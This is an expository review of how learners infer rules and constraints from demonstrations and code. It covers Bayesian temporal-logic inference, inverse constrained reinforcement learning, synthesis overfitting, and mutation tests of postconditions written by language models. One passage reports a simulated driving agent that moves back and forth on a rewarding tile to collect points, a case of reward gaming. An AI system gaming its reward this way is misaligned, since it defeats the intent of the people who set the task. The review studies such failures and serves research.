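After three demonstrations, the evidence for the three true orders is the same as for the eight or so accidental ones, since all of these pairs have kept their order three times out of three. If a learner treats the pairs separately and doubles the odds of an order with each demonstration that satisfies it, three demonstrations multiply the odds by eight. The outcome then depends on how likely the learner considered an order to begin with:

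| Initial odds against each order | Odds after 3 demonstrations | Orders kept | Odds after 10 demonstrations | Orders kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 in favour | 3 true, about 8 accidental | 256 to 1 in favour | 3 true, about 0.6 accidental |
| 20 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 against | None | 51 to 1 in favour | 3 true, about 0.6 accidental |

From the same three demonstrations, one learner adds about eight spurious conditions and another drops all three true ones. A designer could not set the initial odds to keep the true orders and discard the accidental ones without already knowing something about plates and forks. Ten varied demonstrations nearly solve the problem for both learners.

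### Learning the rules of the dinner table

Shah and colleagues tested these ideas with a program whose formulas join clauses with "and". Each clause requires something to hold throughout, to happen eventually, or to happen before something else. They treat each clause as a fair coin toss, so only one of the 2^N possible outcomes for a formula with N clauses satisfies all of them. They therefore give a demonstration a weight of 2^N if it satisfies the formula and a constant weight, ε, if it doesn't. Each extra clause doubles the likelihood of every demonstration that still satisfies the formula.

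Shah and colleagues note that this agrees with the formula of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues if the demonstrator almost never makes a mistake and random behaviour satisfies each clause half the time. But ordering clauses are not independent of one another. If the large plate precedes the small one and the small one precedes the bowl, the large plate must also precede the bowl, yet the program counts this as a third clause and doubles the weight again.

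For a complete order of eight pieces, the program counts 28 clauses and so assigns a weight of 2²⁸, about 268 million, although such an order is only 40,320 times stricter than having no ordering rule. Under one of the priors that Shah and colleagues used, having no ordering rule starts out 107 times as likely as any particular complete order. After a single demonstration, the program would therefore favour the demonstrated order over no ordering rule by about 2.5 million to one. Correct counting would reduce the odds to 377 to one, which is still high for one demonstration.

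#### What happened without the size principle

The first tests used a simulated agent that visited several points while avoiding five threats, whose positions changed each time. In one scenario, it had to visit four points in a fixed order. Shah and colleagues compared their likelihood function with one that gives the same weight, 1 − ε, to any demonstration that satisfies the formula, however many clauses the formula has.

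Without the size principle, the program favoured simple, uninformative formulas that fitted every demonstration, and additional demonstrations did not reduce the number of different formulas it rated as plausible. With the size principle, it came closer to the full specification, and the number of plausible formulas fell as demonstrations were added.

The prior explains why extra data did not help. It gave each clause about a point or a threat an 80% chance of being in the formula. If every demonstration satisfies a clause and the likelihood ignores the number of clauses, that chance stays at 80% however many demonstrations there are. With nine such clauses (four points and five threats), an average of 1.8 would always be missing. If each clause instead doubles the likelihood of a demonstration, five demonstrations raise the odds for each clause from 4 to 1 to 128 to 1, and an average of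 only 0.07 would be missing.

This comparison is weaker evidence about ordering conditions than it may seem. Every formula under this prior put all four points in some complete order, so the program could get the order wrong but not leave it out. A formula could be simpler only by omitting a point to visit or a threat to avoid.

#### Two priors over orders

Shah and colleagues then kept the size principle and compared two priors that allow partial orders. One builds separate chains, with a fixed order within each chain and no order between chains. The other builds trees, in which one event can precede several others that have no order among themselves. The tree prior tends to produce longer chains.

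| True order | Separate chains | Trees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | Recovered the exact rules with enough demonstrations | Closer with few demonstrations, but still missed orders after 30 |
| 1, 3, 5, with 2 and 4 free | True rules among the top five formulas from 10 demonstrations | The same |
| None, with five points | True rules ranked first from 10 demonstrations | The same, but with more extra orders among the other formulas |

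The tree prior led to missing orders in a task with many true orders and to extra orders in a task with none. In these tests, whether orders were missing or extra depended on the task as well as the prior.

#### The fork and the spoon

Six people provided 71 demonstrations for the real table. With the tree prior and all 71 demonstrations, the program's most probable formula contained the true rules and an extra rule that the fork goes down before the spoon. Nobody had asked for this order, and four of the demonstrations broke it.

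Chance does not explain the extra rule, since accidental orders almost never last through 71 random demonstrations. People evidently had a habit of placing the fork first, and the program allows for some mistakes by demonstrators. Shah and colleagues set ε so that one demonstration that breaks a formula cancels four that satisfy it. The four exceptions therefore cancel 16 of the 67 demonstrations that put the fork first, leaving 51 in favour of the rule.

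Their formula gives a similar result. For this task ε is about 103. The true specification has 12 clauses (one for the centrepiece, eight for the pieces and three for the order), so a demonstration that satisfies it has a weight of 2¹², or 4,096. Adding the fork rule doubles the weight of 67 demonstrations and reduces the weight of the other four from 4,096 to 103, a factor of about 40 each. The net effect is

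2⁶⁷ / 40⁴ ≈ 58 trillion

in favour of the spurious rule. It would have survived as many as 11 exceptions.

This calculation treats ε as a weight, as the published likelihood does. But Shah and colleagues compute ε in a way that suggests it might be a penalty on the log-likelihood. If so, a single exception would have outweighed all 67 doublings, and the program should have rejected the rule. The program kept the rule, which supports treating ε as a weight, unless its search missed a better formula because it drew only 10,000 samples.

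The results are less clear with the separate-chains prior. *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, an earlier account by Shah, Kamath and colleagues, reports that the program always identified the true rules. The later account reports only that they were always among its five most probable formulas, so the top formula may sometimes have contained the fork rule too. This prior makes the fork rule only 2.6 times less likely in advance, far too little to offset a factor of 58 trillion.

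The information-gain formula would have made the same mistake, because it cannot distinguish a strong habit with a few exceptions from a rule that people occasionally break. With p = 67/71 and q = 1/2, it favours the fork rule over "anything goes" by a factor of about 2⁴⁹.

Shah and colleagues report more than 90% similarity between the inferred and true specifications, measured as the number of clauses the two share divided by the number that appear in either. If the true specification has 12 clauses, adding a spurious clause gives 12/13 and dropping a clause gives 11/12, both about 92%. Readers therefore cannot tell from a score in this range whether the program added or dropped a clause, or whether that clause concerned order.

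#### Spurious conditions that are not about order

The air-combat missions include labelled failures. An expert acting as mission commander judged whether each of the 24 simulated missions had met three objectives. One objective was to lose no more than a quarter of the friendly aircraft, but the formula the program inferred for it also required shooting down three quarters of the enemy aircraft and releasing the strike aircraft's weapons. Shah and colleagues explain that these events often accompanied success, although the objective did not require them.

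This formula contained no ordering rules, so a learner can also add other kinds of spurious conditions. Labelled failures did not prevent the mistake, probably because the friendly aircraft survived without the usual victory in too few of the 24 missions.

In the table example, more demonstrations from the same people would strengthen the fork rule, because the evidence would accumulate while the ratio stayed at about 67 to 4. If one person deliberately started with the spoon, the program would treat that as a fifth mistake. Removing the rule would require demonstrations from people with different habits, or someone to label the spoon-first traces as correct. It would also help to know how much effort each order took, because someone who goes to extra trouble to put the fork down first is more likely to be following a rule than someone who could just as easily have started with the spoon.

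## Inferring constraints from what a demonstrator gave up

The extra effort a demonstrator makes can reveal a rule that correct examples alone would not establish. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker way to the goal, but a lion occupies it, so an expert who knows this takes the upper one. A learner that knows only that the expert wants to arrive quickly can infer that something rules out the lower bridge, even if it never sees the lion attack anyone.

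Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) prove a strict version of this argument in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. Suppose a demonstrator earns the most reward possible without breaking a constraint. Any trace from the same starting point that earns more must break a constraint, because otherwise the demonstrator could have followed it and earned more.

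### Where the argument can go wrong

The learner has to know what the demonstrator wanted. A driver may take the coast road instead of a faster motorway because of the view. A learner that assumes the driver cares only about time would conclude that the motorway is forbidden. If it instead assumes the driver loves scenery, it would miss a road closure that forced the detour.

The demonstrator also has to be close to optimal. Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of inference on simulated robots that had to stay in front of a boundary at position −3. For one robot, the boundary estimated from a single demonstration was −2.98. For another, whose demonstration fitted the conditions for optimal behaviour less well, the estimate was −2.05, which would forbid almost one unit of permitted ground.

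We can infer that a demonstrator gave up a better route only if that route was available. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because its engine can't. Both look like constraints in the recordings, but only the speed limit should apply to a car with a better engine. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that the problem is general. These methods recover the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, rather than the set of failures themselves, such as driving off a cliff. A vehicle with better brakes can safely get closer to the edge, so a constraint learned from one vehicle may be wrong for another.

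Finally, this inference requires that the demonstrator knew about the easier route. Someone who has never heard of the lower bridge will also take the upper one, and their recording will look the same as the expert's.

### Choosing the most likely constraint

Scobee and Sastry turn the argument into a calculation. They assume that the learner knows the reward R and, as in maximum entropy IRL, that a demonstrator with no constraints would follow each possible trace with probability

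P(trace) = e^R(trace) / Z

where Z is the sum of e^R over all possible traces. A constraint C removes some traces and leaves a smaller sum, Z(C). For N demonstrations,

P(demonstrations | C) = e^(total reward of the demonstrations) / Z(C)^N

if none of them breaks C, and 0 otherwise. The rewards of the demonstrations are fixed, so the best constraint is the one that makes Z(C) smallest. In other words, it removes the most probability from traces that nobody demonstrated. (If all traces earned the same reward, Z(C) would be proportional to the number of traces left, and this would be the size principle.)

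Suppose a person can carry a plate to its place by three routes, and five people all go around the near side of the centrepiece:

| Route | Reward | Probability with no constraint | Probability if crossing is banned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Across the centrepiece | −1 | 72% | 0 |
| Around the near side | −2 | 27% | 95% |
| Around the far side | −5 | 1% | 5% |

Banning the route across the centrepiece makes each demonstration 3.6 times as probable, and all five together about 600 times as probable. Banning the far side instead makes all five together only 7% more probable. The method therefore bans crossing the centrepiece, recalculates the probabilities, and looks for the next constraint.

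The search needs a stopping rule, because each further ban that no demonstration breaks improves the fit at least slightly. Scobee and Sastry measure the fit by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the predicted mix of traces matches the observed one. If every demonstration follows the same route, the divergence is minus the natural logarithm of that route's predicted probability. Banning the crossing reduces it from 1.33 to 0.05. Banning the far side as well would remove only the remaining 0.05, less than the 0.1 threshold that Scobee and Sastry use in their main examples, so the search stops. If the person had a rule against the far side, the learner has dropped it.

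More demonstrations of the same kind would not help, because the divergence depends on the proportions of the demonstrations, not their number. After 100 demonstrations, the far-side ban would make the data about 130 times as probable but would still improve the fit by 0.05. A lower threshold would let this rule in, along with more accidental rules.

#### Tests on a grid and on people

Scobee and Sastry first tried the method on a nine-by-nine grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. The constraints it inferred were all real, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the bottom right corner, so an agent would hardly ever have chosen that move even without the ban.

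Scobee and Sastry then recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. To estimate the reward, they used recordings of people walking through the same space without the obstacle. The method found an obstacle in the middle. It marked only some of the squares the obstacle covered, but those made visits to the others unlikely. It also marked three squares that were free. They note that a lower threshold could have found the missing squares but might also have added more false ones.

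A single demonstration that breaks a constraint rules it out. This would have removed the spurious fork-before-spoon rule, which four recordings broke, but it would also remove a real rule that one person forgot once. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, therefore replace bans with penalties, since people break the speed limit in an emergency. The learned reward is the known reward minus these penalties, so a condition can again be present in the reward but outweighed.

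### Larger problems

Checking every possible ban is impractical for a robot whose position and joint angles vary continuously. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning, the method of Anwar and colleagues, instead trains a neural network whose output for each state and action is near 1 if the pair is permitted and near 0 if it is forbidden. A trace's score is the product of these outputs, so a single forbidden step brings the score close to 0.

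Training alternates between two stages. First, an agent learns to maximize the known reward while avoiding what the network forbids. Then the network is trained to give higher outputs for the demonstrator's steps and lower outputs for the agent's. If the agent finds a shortcut that the demonstrator never used, the network learns to forbid it. A further term pushes all the outputs towards 1, which keeps the constraints few. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses a related version, in which the constraint is the one that best separates the states the agent visits from those the demonstrator visits.

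In one test, an agent was supposed to drive around a track and earned 3 points whenever it drove onto a marked tile. Without a constraint, it moved back and forth on one tile to collect more points. With the learned constraint, it earned about as much as the expert under the true rules. Anwar and colleagues also trained two simulated robots that could walk backwards more easily than forwards, in an environment where they were not allowed to go back beyond a certain line. Their method and an adapted imitation method both matched the expert.

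Anwar and colleagues applied the constraint each method had learned from one robot to two others, a simple point-shaped robot and a walker with two disabled legs. Only the constraint from inverse constrained reinforcement learning allowed expert-level performance. The other learned constraints prevented all violations but forbade so much that the robots earned less reward than robots with no constraint. Counting violations alone would not have revealed these spurious conditions.

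Zhang and colleagues don't let the agent explore, because that could be dangerous outside a simulator. Their method learns a model of the environment from the demonstrations, makes small random changes to the demonstrator's actions inside that model, and treats the changes that would have earned more reward as violations. They compared it with ICSDICE, an earlier method that needs recordings of behaviour that may break the constraint, as well as demonstrations. In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the inferred and true forbidden regions (the area they share divided by the area they cover together) averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE. On five simulated robot tasks, the new method led to 35% to 97% fewer violations.

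Zhang and colleagues counted the highest-scoring 15% of positions as forbidden for every method, so the maze comparison shows how well each method located the forbidden region but not how strict each method was. Like Anwar and colleagues, they judge each state and action separately, so neither group's method could learn the drying rule without a "wet" marker in the state.

### Shared rules and unknown goals

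Drivers at a junction have different destinations but must follow the same traffic rules. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) infer such shared constraints without knowing the drivers' goals. They assume that each constraint limits a weighted sum of expected feature totals, such as the time a car spends speeding. If two policies stay within such a limit, a policy that tosses a coin to choose between them does too. Every mixture of safe demonstrations is therefore safe, and their method, CoCoRL, allows exactly these mixtures.

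Suppose one safe driver speeds for four minutes per trip and never tailgates, while another tailgates for two minutes and never speeds. The method allows two minutes of speeding with one of tailgating. It doesn't allow four minutes of speeding with two of tailgating, which might be unsafe. It also excludes a driver who never does either, because the learner has no evidence that less speeding is better. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions.

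This approach infers nothing from what the demonstrators gave up, so it stays safe even if they were far from optimal. But it adds spurious constraints instead of dropping real ones, and the spurious ones disappear only if the demonstrators' goals are varied enough. To prove that the method eventually finds the best safe policy, Lindner and colleagues assume that the demonstrators are approximately optimal.

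They also prove that ordinary IRL can fail here even in principle, much as no weights worked for the robot that had to divide its time between two regions. For example, a driver may be allowed to take a quiet shortcut on at most half of all trips. Any reward that makes it optimal to take the shortcut exactly half the time must value both routes equally, so taking it every time is also optimal.

In simulated grids with limits on how often an agent could enter certain cells, CoCoRL always produced safe policies, and none of the IRL methods did. In a driving simulator, CoCoRL learned from left and right turns and then had to go straight. It remained safe. The IRL policies usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward. CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards. When the optimizer couldn't find a policy in the safe set,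 the car stopped before the junction.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* sorts demonstrators into groups with similar preferences, learns a reward for each group, and infers the constraints that all the groups share.

### Learning an order from a detour

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, apply the argument to rules about order. They assume that a demonstration's cost is at most 1 + δ times the lowest cost of any acceptable trace, where δ is known. Their program proposes a short formula that fits the demonstrations, then searches for a trace that satisfies the formula but has a cost below the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ. Any such trace must break the real rule, so the program gets a wrong example without anyone having to perform it. It adds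 the trace to a list of wrong examples and proposes another formula that excludes it. When it can find no such trace, it accepts the formula.

One test used a simulated robot that had to visit a mug, a coffee machine and a goal, in that order, while avoiding obstacles. From a single demonstration on one floor plan, the program learned that the mug comes before the coffee machine but not that the coffee machine comes before the goal, because the most efficient route on that floor plan already reached them in that order. On another floor plan, visiting the goal before the coffee machine would have been more efficient, but the demonstrator doubled back to the coffee machine first. With both demonstrations, the program recovered the full rule.

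Chou and colleagues then had a person demonstrate a drinks task twice in virtual reality. The robot arm had to press a tap's button, grasp a cup and take it to a customer, keeping the cup level from the moment it was grasped. The program's first formula allowed the arm to press the button and grasp the cup in either order, and required the cup to be level only once it reached the customer. The second formula corrected the rule about keeping the cup level, and the third, which also corrected the order, was right. Only one of the two demonstrations showed that the button had to come before the cup, because in the other the arm's starting position made that order the most efficient anyway.

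With δ set to 0.7 for this task, the program could detect an ordering rule only if the rule made a demonstration's cost over 70% higher than that of the best trace that broke it. Allowing for clumsy demonstrators makes the program more likely to drop rules that add only a little to the cost.

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) combines this idea with reinforcement learning. The program searches for a formula that every demonstration satisfies and earlier agents broke, then trains a new agent to earn as much reward as possible under that formula. As with a reward machine, the agent's state includes its progress through the formula. In new environments, the five comparison methods, including three that evaluate one state and action at a time, broke the true rule in more than 85.9% of runs, with one exception. ILCL had the lowest violation rate in every task, but its rate was still 63.3% when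 the task was inserting a peg into a hole.

ILCL can also recover only part of an order. In one task, the agent had to visit red, green and blue regions in that sequence. The formula that Cho and colleagues give as an example was

(◇blue U green) U red

Among traces that satisfied this formula, 18.5% broke the true rule. One loophole is that "until red" is satisfied immediately if the agent starts in the red region, so the formula requires neither green nor blue.

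### Rules that cost nothing to follow

The missing diagonal move and the missing coffee rule have the same cause. A constraint is binding if it makes the demonstrator give something up. When a constraint isn't binding, demonstrators with and without it behave almost identically.

Suppose a person wants the large plate down before the small one, and the only alternative is the reverse order. Under Scobee and Sastry's model, the evidence depends on how much reward the person gains or loses by following the rule:

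| Effect of following the rule | How often people with no rule would use the same order | Improvement in fit from adding the rule | Demonstrations needed for 100 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Costs 3 | 5% | 3.05 | 2 |
| Makes no difference | 50% | 0.69 | 7 |
| Saves 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 37 |
| Saves 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 95 |
| Saves 5 | 99% | 0.01 | 686 |

With a threshold of 0.1, the method drops the rules in the last two rows no matter how many demonstrations it is given. Those rows contain even weak evidence only because the model assumes that people sometimes choose the worse order by mistake. If people never made that mistake, no number of demonstrations would reveal a rule that saves effort.

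Stacked plates are one such case, and there saving effort produces the right order without a rule. But if the plates go side by side and the small one is closer to the robot, saving effort favours the wrong order.

Habits cause the same difficulty. If the learner treats starting with the fork and starting with the spoon as equally easy, each recording that starts with the fork doubles the odds that a rule requires it. If the learner penalizes breaking a habit, the habit explains the recordings, and they provide almost no evidence for a rule. This correctly removes the spurious fork rule, but it would also hide a real rule about the plates that people follow by habit. Estimating the reward from earlier recordings, as Scobee and Sastry did for their volunteers, carries this risk because any rule people already followed in those recordings can become part of the reward. CoCoRL, by contrast,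 would treat the order of the cutlery as compulsory if that order were one of its features and everyone started with the fork.

Ordering rules may be especially likely to go unnoticed, because people often have practical reasons for the order they use. But none of these experiments tests whether ordering rules are missed more often than other rules, and the diagonal move shows that a ban on a single action can be missed in the same way.

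A demonstration in which following the rule means giving up reward is much stronger evidence for the rule than another ordinary demonstration. If someone puts the small plate on top of the pile, a person who wants the large plate down first has to move the small one aside. If doing so sacrifices 3 units of reward, one demonstration multiplies the odds of the rule over no rule by 21, and two multiply them by about 445. Setting up this test requires suspecting the rule beforehand. Varying the layout at random can expose some of the same rules without that suspicion, as the second floor plan did for the coffee machine.

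## Incomplete conditions in synthesized programs and specifications

Missing conditions are easier to count in software than in everyday life, because a computer can check a specification against thousands of wrong outputs. A specification for a sorting program might require only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, and so does one that always returns 1, 2, 3. Both fail if the specification also requires the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. This second requirement isn't enough alone, because a program that returns its input unchanged meets it. For an input of three different digits, 220 lists of three digits are in ascending order and six contain the right digits, but only one meets both requirements.

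A sorting program's output must be in ascending order and contain the same elements as the input. The second requirement is easy to overlook. *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) gives five specifications for a sorting program to illustrate that the same condition can take different forms. All five check only for ascending order, so an empty output list satisfies all five.

A postcondition restricts what a program may return, and a precondition restricts which inputs it has to handle. A verifier is software that tries to prove that a program meets its postconditions for every input the preconditions allow. A successful proof doesn't show that the specification covers what the person wanted. For example, any program meets the postcondition "true".

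### Filtering odd numbers

MBPP, a widely used collection of short programming problems, includes the task of picking the odd numbers out of a list. Given 5, 2, 3, 8, 1, the program should return 5, 3, 1. The specification "the output contains exactly the odd numbers in the input" would also accept 1, 3, 5 and four other incorrect orderings.

*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier method accepted a specification for this task that did not require the program to preserve order. That method alters a correct output in several ways and checks that the specification rejects every altered version. The alterations probably changed, added or removed numbers but never rearranged them, so the method couldn't detect the missing requirement.

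Faria and colleagues' method rejected the same specification. It uses the verifier to try to prove, from the specification alone, that a test input must lead to the expected output. The proof fails if the specification also allows 1, 3, 5. When a task has several right answers, the test lists them all.

They tried the method on 110 programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, wrote the specifications from the code, a short description and some tests. For 106 programs, the result was logically equivalent to an expert's specification. This doesn't show how often the models would omit conditions about order without help, because the tests filtered out weak specifications, and the prompt for repairing a failed attempt included a reminder that postconditions often need to preserve order.

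Three of the other four specifications lacked a precondition, such as the requirement that a list not be empty. The fourth added a condition about order. The description allowed any position at which an item occurs in a list, but the code happened to return the first one, and the model's specification made that a requirement.

The order of items in a list is a relation between positions, not between events in time. A postcondition compares the start of a run with its end, so it can enforce an order of events only if the result records that order, as a stack of plates records the order in which they were placed. Studies of postconditions therefore provide evidence about relations and joint requirements, but very little about timing.

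### Overfitting to a few examples

A synthesizer is software that searches for a program that fits a set of examples. Many programs fit the same examples, so the synthesizer can overfit by picking one that fails on other inputs.

*SYNGUAR* (Wang, Baluta and colleagues, 2021) describes a user who wants commas between the first four words of a text. From two examples, the synthesizer produced a program that took the first two characters as the first word, because both examples had two characters before the first separator. The user meant a position relative to the separator, but the program used an absolute one. To find the second word, the program counted from the wrong reference point, the first number in the text. The synthesizer was still overfitting after nine examples.

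The number of programs that fit the examples fell quickly but unevenly (the counts are upper bounds):

| Examples seen | Programs that still fit |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | about 10⁴² |
| 2 | about 10²⁰ |
| 4 | 304,128 |
| 5 | 304,128 |
| 6 | 864 |
| 8 | 144 |
| 10 | 144 |
| 12 | 18 |

The fifth, ninth and tenth examples eliminated no programs. If several programs remain and the search can't ask the user about an input on which they differ, it returns the one it ranks highest. The ranking often favors short programs.

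#### How many examples are enough

Suppose a program gives the wrong output for more than a share ε of inputs. The chance that it fits one randomly drawn example is less than 1 − ε, and the chance that it fits m of them is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If H programs still fit the earlier examples, the chance that any bad one among them survives m more is at most H·e^(−εm). To keep this below δ, the synthesizer needs

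m > (1/ε)(ln H + ln(1/δ))

When 18 programs remain, 137 more examples (149 in total) are enough to keep the error within 5%, with a 2% risk of exceeding it. Applying the formula after the first example would have required about 2,000 more. Wang and colleagues therefore recalculate the number needed as examples arrive and the pool of programs shrinks.

Without this method, the synthesizer found the correct program for none of 16 text-editing tasks from four random examples. With it, the synthesizer solved 14, using about 197 examples on average. On a second set of 59 tasks, a different synthesizer solved 36 without the method and 53 with it, but needed about 357 examples on average instead of two to ten.

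Few people would type 197 examples into a spreadsheet, and the guarantee still allows errors on 5% of inputs. If a condition matters for only one input in a thousand, a program can ignore it and still meet the guarantee. Covering that condition means setting ε to 0.001, which would require 6,803 more examples for the same 18 programs. The examples also have to come from the same source as the program's later inputs, so a guarantee based on recordings with the plate in its usual place doesn't extend to a table where someone has moved it.

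#### Richer languages allow more wrong programs

A synthesizer can only build programs from the operations in its language. Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019), in *Overfitting in Synthesis*, tested five synthesizers on 180 problems with six languages, ranging from simple equalities to arbitrary integer arithmetic. Each synthesizer repeatedly proposes a rule that fits the examples so far, and a checker either proves the rule correct or returns an input on which it fails. That input becomes a new example.

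On one problem, the synthesizer LoopInvGen needed 19 rounds with a language of simple comparisons and 88 with full arithmetic, where it tried conditions such as x²y > 1 even though its final answer contained no multiplication. With only equalities, it could not solve the problem. Adding every pairwise relation for the fork involves the same trade-off, because the extra relations may include the one that is needed but also add irrelevant conditions to search. Padhi and colleagues also prove that, for any number of examples, if the language is rich enough, every synthesizer will fail on some problem when given only that many examples.

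Overfitting explains only part of the slowdown from a richer language. When a richer language slowed LoopInvGen, the number of rounds rose in 27% of cases and stayed the same in 67%. In the 67%, the slowdown came mainly from the larger number of programs to search.

In these experiments, overfitting added time but didn't lead to wrong answers, because the checker had a complete specification. Someone who teaches by example usually has no such checker, so they can end up using a program that overfits.

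### Testing specifications with mutants

Mutation testing measures how much a specification leaves out. A tool makes small changes to a correct program, such as replacing "less than" with "at most" or deleting a line, and checks each changed version, called a mutant, against the specification. A mutant that the specification accepts suggests a missing condition, unless the change did not affect what the program does.

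*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) describes a program that collects the items two lists share. Its specification required every item in the result to be in both lists. After the paper's tool deleted the step that adds items, the program always returned an empty list. The verifier still accepted it, because an empty list has no items that could violate the requirement. The specification should also have required every shared item to be in the result.

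Amaral and colleagues generated 118,458 mutants from 794 Dafny programs. On average, a program's specifications killed 82% of its mutants. The researchers inspected 284 surviving mutants from 24 programs by hand. Of these, 157 behaved exactly like the original program, 50 were unclear, and 77 revealed a weak specification.

Those 77 came from only five specifications, four of them written by language models. Three had the same gap as the shared-items example. The fourth, for inserting a value into a search tree, required the result to be a valid tree but did not require it to contain the new value. The fifth, for adding up the common divisors of two numbers, required only that the sum be at least as large as each divisor. All five specifications kept one part of a joint requirement and dropped another, and none of the dropped parts concerned order.

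*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in a specification for finding the largest number in a list. The specification requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list but does not require it to be in the list, so it accepts 100 as the maximum of 3, 1, 4, 1, 5.

Mutants that swap two neighbouring statements, or two inputs to the same operation, look like direct tests of order and relations. Excluding mutants that were invalid or that the verifier could not decide in time, 64% of statement swaps and 47% of input swaps survived, compared with 28% of all mutants. But swapping two steps that don't affect each other changes nothing, so many of these survivors may be harmless. Only two of the 77 revealing mutants came from swapping statements, and none came from swapping inputs.

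### What language models leave out

Zhang and Zhai used mutants to measure the completeness of postconditions written by language models. Their benchmark has 420 tasks from 121 open-source projects, half in Python and half in Java, with an average of about 24 mutants per task. They count a set of postconditions as correct if the original program satisfies it on all the project's tests, and as complete if it also kills every mutant. The models worked from the code, a description, or both. GPT-5 wrote complete sets for at most 17% of the Python tasks and 43% of the Java tasks.

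| Model | Correct | Correct and complete |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 48% | 26% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21% | 9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11% | 4% |

These figures are averages over both languages and all three kinds of input. The models date from 2025, and some of their failures came from unfamiliar notation. When GPT-5 had both the code and the description, adding a short guide to the notation raised its share of correct sets from 52% to 77%, but its share of complete sets only from 30% to 40%.

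Zhang and Zhai examined 50 surviving mutants from GPT-5 and Claude to find out what the incomplete sets had missed. In 78% of cases, the postconditions constrained the program's return value too loosely. In 16%, they left part of an object's state unconstrained, and in 6%, they crashed on the mutant instead of rejecting it.

These categories don't include order or relations, so the analysis doesn't show how often models lose them. Lost order could explain some of the 26% of cases that involved lists and other built-in collections, but not the 34% that involved single values such as numbers. In one single-value case, the output was the distance between two points. The incomplete set of conditions required the distance to be non-negative and to be zero exactly when the points coincide. It therefore kept one relation between input and output, but it left out the formula linking the distance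 to the coordinates.

Task selection also limits what the benchmark can show about timing. Zhang and Zhai excluded 111 of the 531 programs they sampled, often because a postcondition could not capture the behaviour. Many of these programs wrote logs, ran several processes at once or produced items one at a time, and the order of events is especially likely to matter in such programs.

#### Dropped and added conditions

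The same data allow a rough comparison of how often conditions were dropped and added. Claude's postconditions were correct but incomplete in 42% of attempts and incorrect in 37%. In a sample of 50 incorrect sets of postconditions from Claude and GPT-5, 34% failed because they required something that neither the code nor the description supported, and most of the rest misused the notation. One unsupported condition required a name not to begin with an underscore, although the description mentioned only repeated and trailing underscores.

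If the 34% applies equally to both models, Claude added such a condition in about 13% of attempts and dropped one in 42%. For GPT-5, the figures are 18% and 23%. Both models dropped conditions more often than they added them, but the method is better at detecting dropped conditions. Each task has about 24 mutants that can reveal a dropped condition, whereas tests reveal an added condition only if the original program violates it. An unrequested condition that the program happens to satisfy, such as returning the first position of an item, passes every test.

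### Too weak and too strict at once

A specification can ask too little of the output and too much of the input at the same time. In an example from Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, a program turns uppercase letters into lowercase and the reverse, and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote this specification:

- Precondition: the character lies between "A" and "z" in the standard character table.
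- Postcondition: if the character is a lowercase letter, the result is an uppercase letter.

The verifier accepted the specification even though its postcondition is too weak and its precondition is too strict. The postcondition would let the program turn "a" into "Q", or an uppercase letter into anything. The precondition excludes characters such as "+" and "~", which the program handles correctly.

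A mutation score doesn't show which part of a specification to fix. This specification killed 36% of the mutants, and removing the unnecessary precondition raised the score only to 39%. Misu and colleagues therefore calculate four scores: how often the postcondition accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones, and how often the precondition accepts valid inputs and rejects inputs on which the program fails.

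They applied these scores to 14,934 specifications that six language models and two older tools had written and a verifier had accepted. Only 35.6% accepted at least three quarters of the right outputs and rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones. Almost 23% had no postcondition at all.

Houdini, one of the older tools, starts with a large set of possible conditions and removes those the verifier disproves. The verifier never disproves a precondition, so contradictory ones accumulate. In 90.7% of Houdini's accepted specifications that had a postcondition, the preconditions ruled out every valid input. Since a postcondition applies only to inputs the precondition allows, these specifications required nothing of the program. A spurious condition on the input can therefore have the same effect as dropping every condition on the output, so the two kinds of error are harder to count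 separately.

Newer models also omit conditions. With only the verifier's feedback, Codex, a coding agent running gpt-6.1-sol, met the same standard on 60% of tasks in one benchmark and 25% in another. When it could also see the four scores, its results on separate tests rose to 75% and 41%.

### From code to demonstrations

Most of these specifications were inferred from code or descriptions rather than from examples of what someone wanted. If a model reads code that keeps odd numbers in order and then omits that condition from the specification, the omission resembles that of the people who arranged objects inside a box but never mentioned the box when they described the pattern. The code shows that the order is kept, so the omission doesn't come from the kind of ambiguity that arises when every demonstration puts the fork in the same place.

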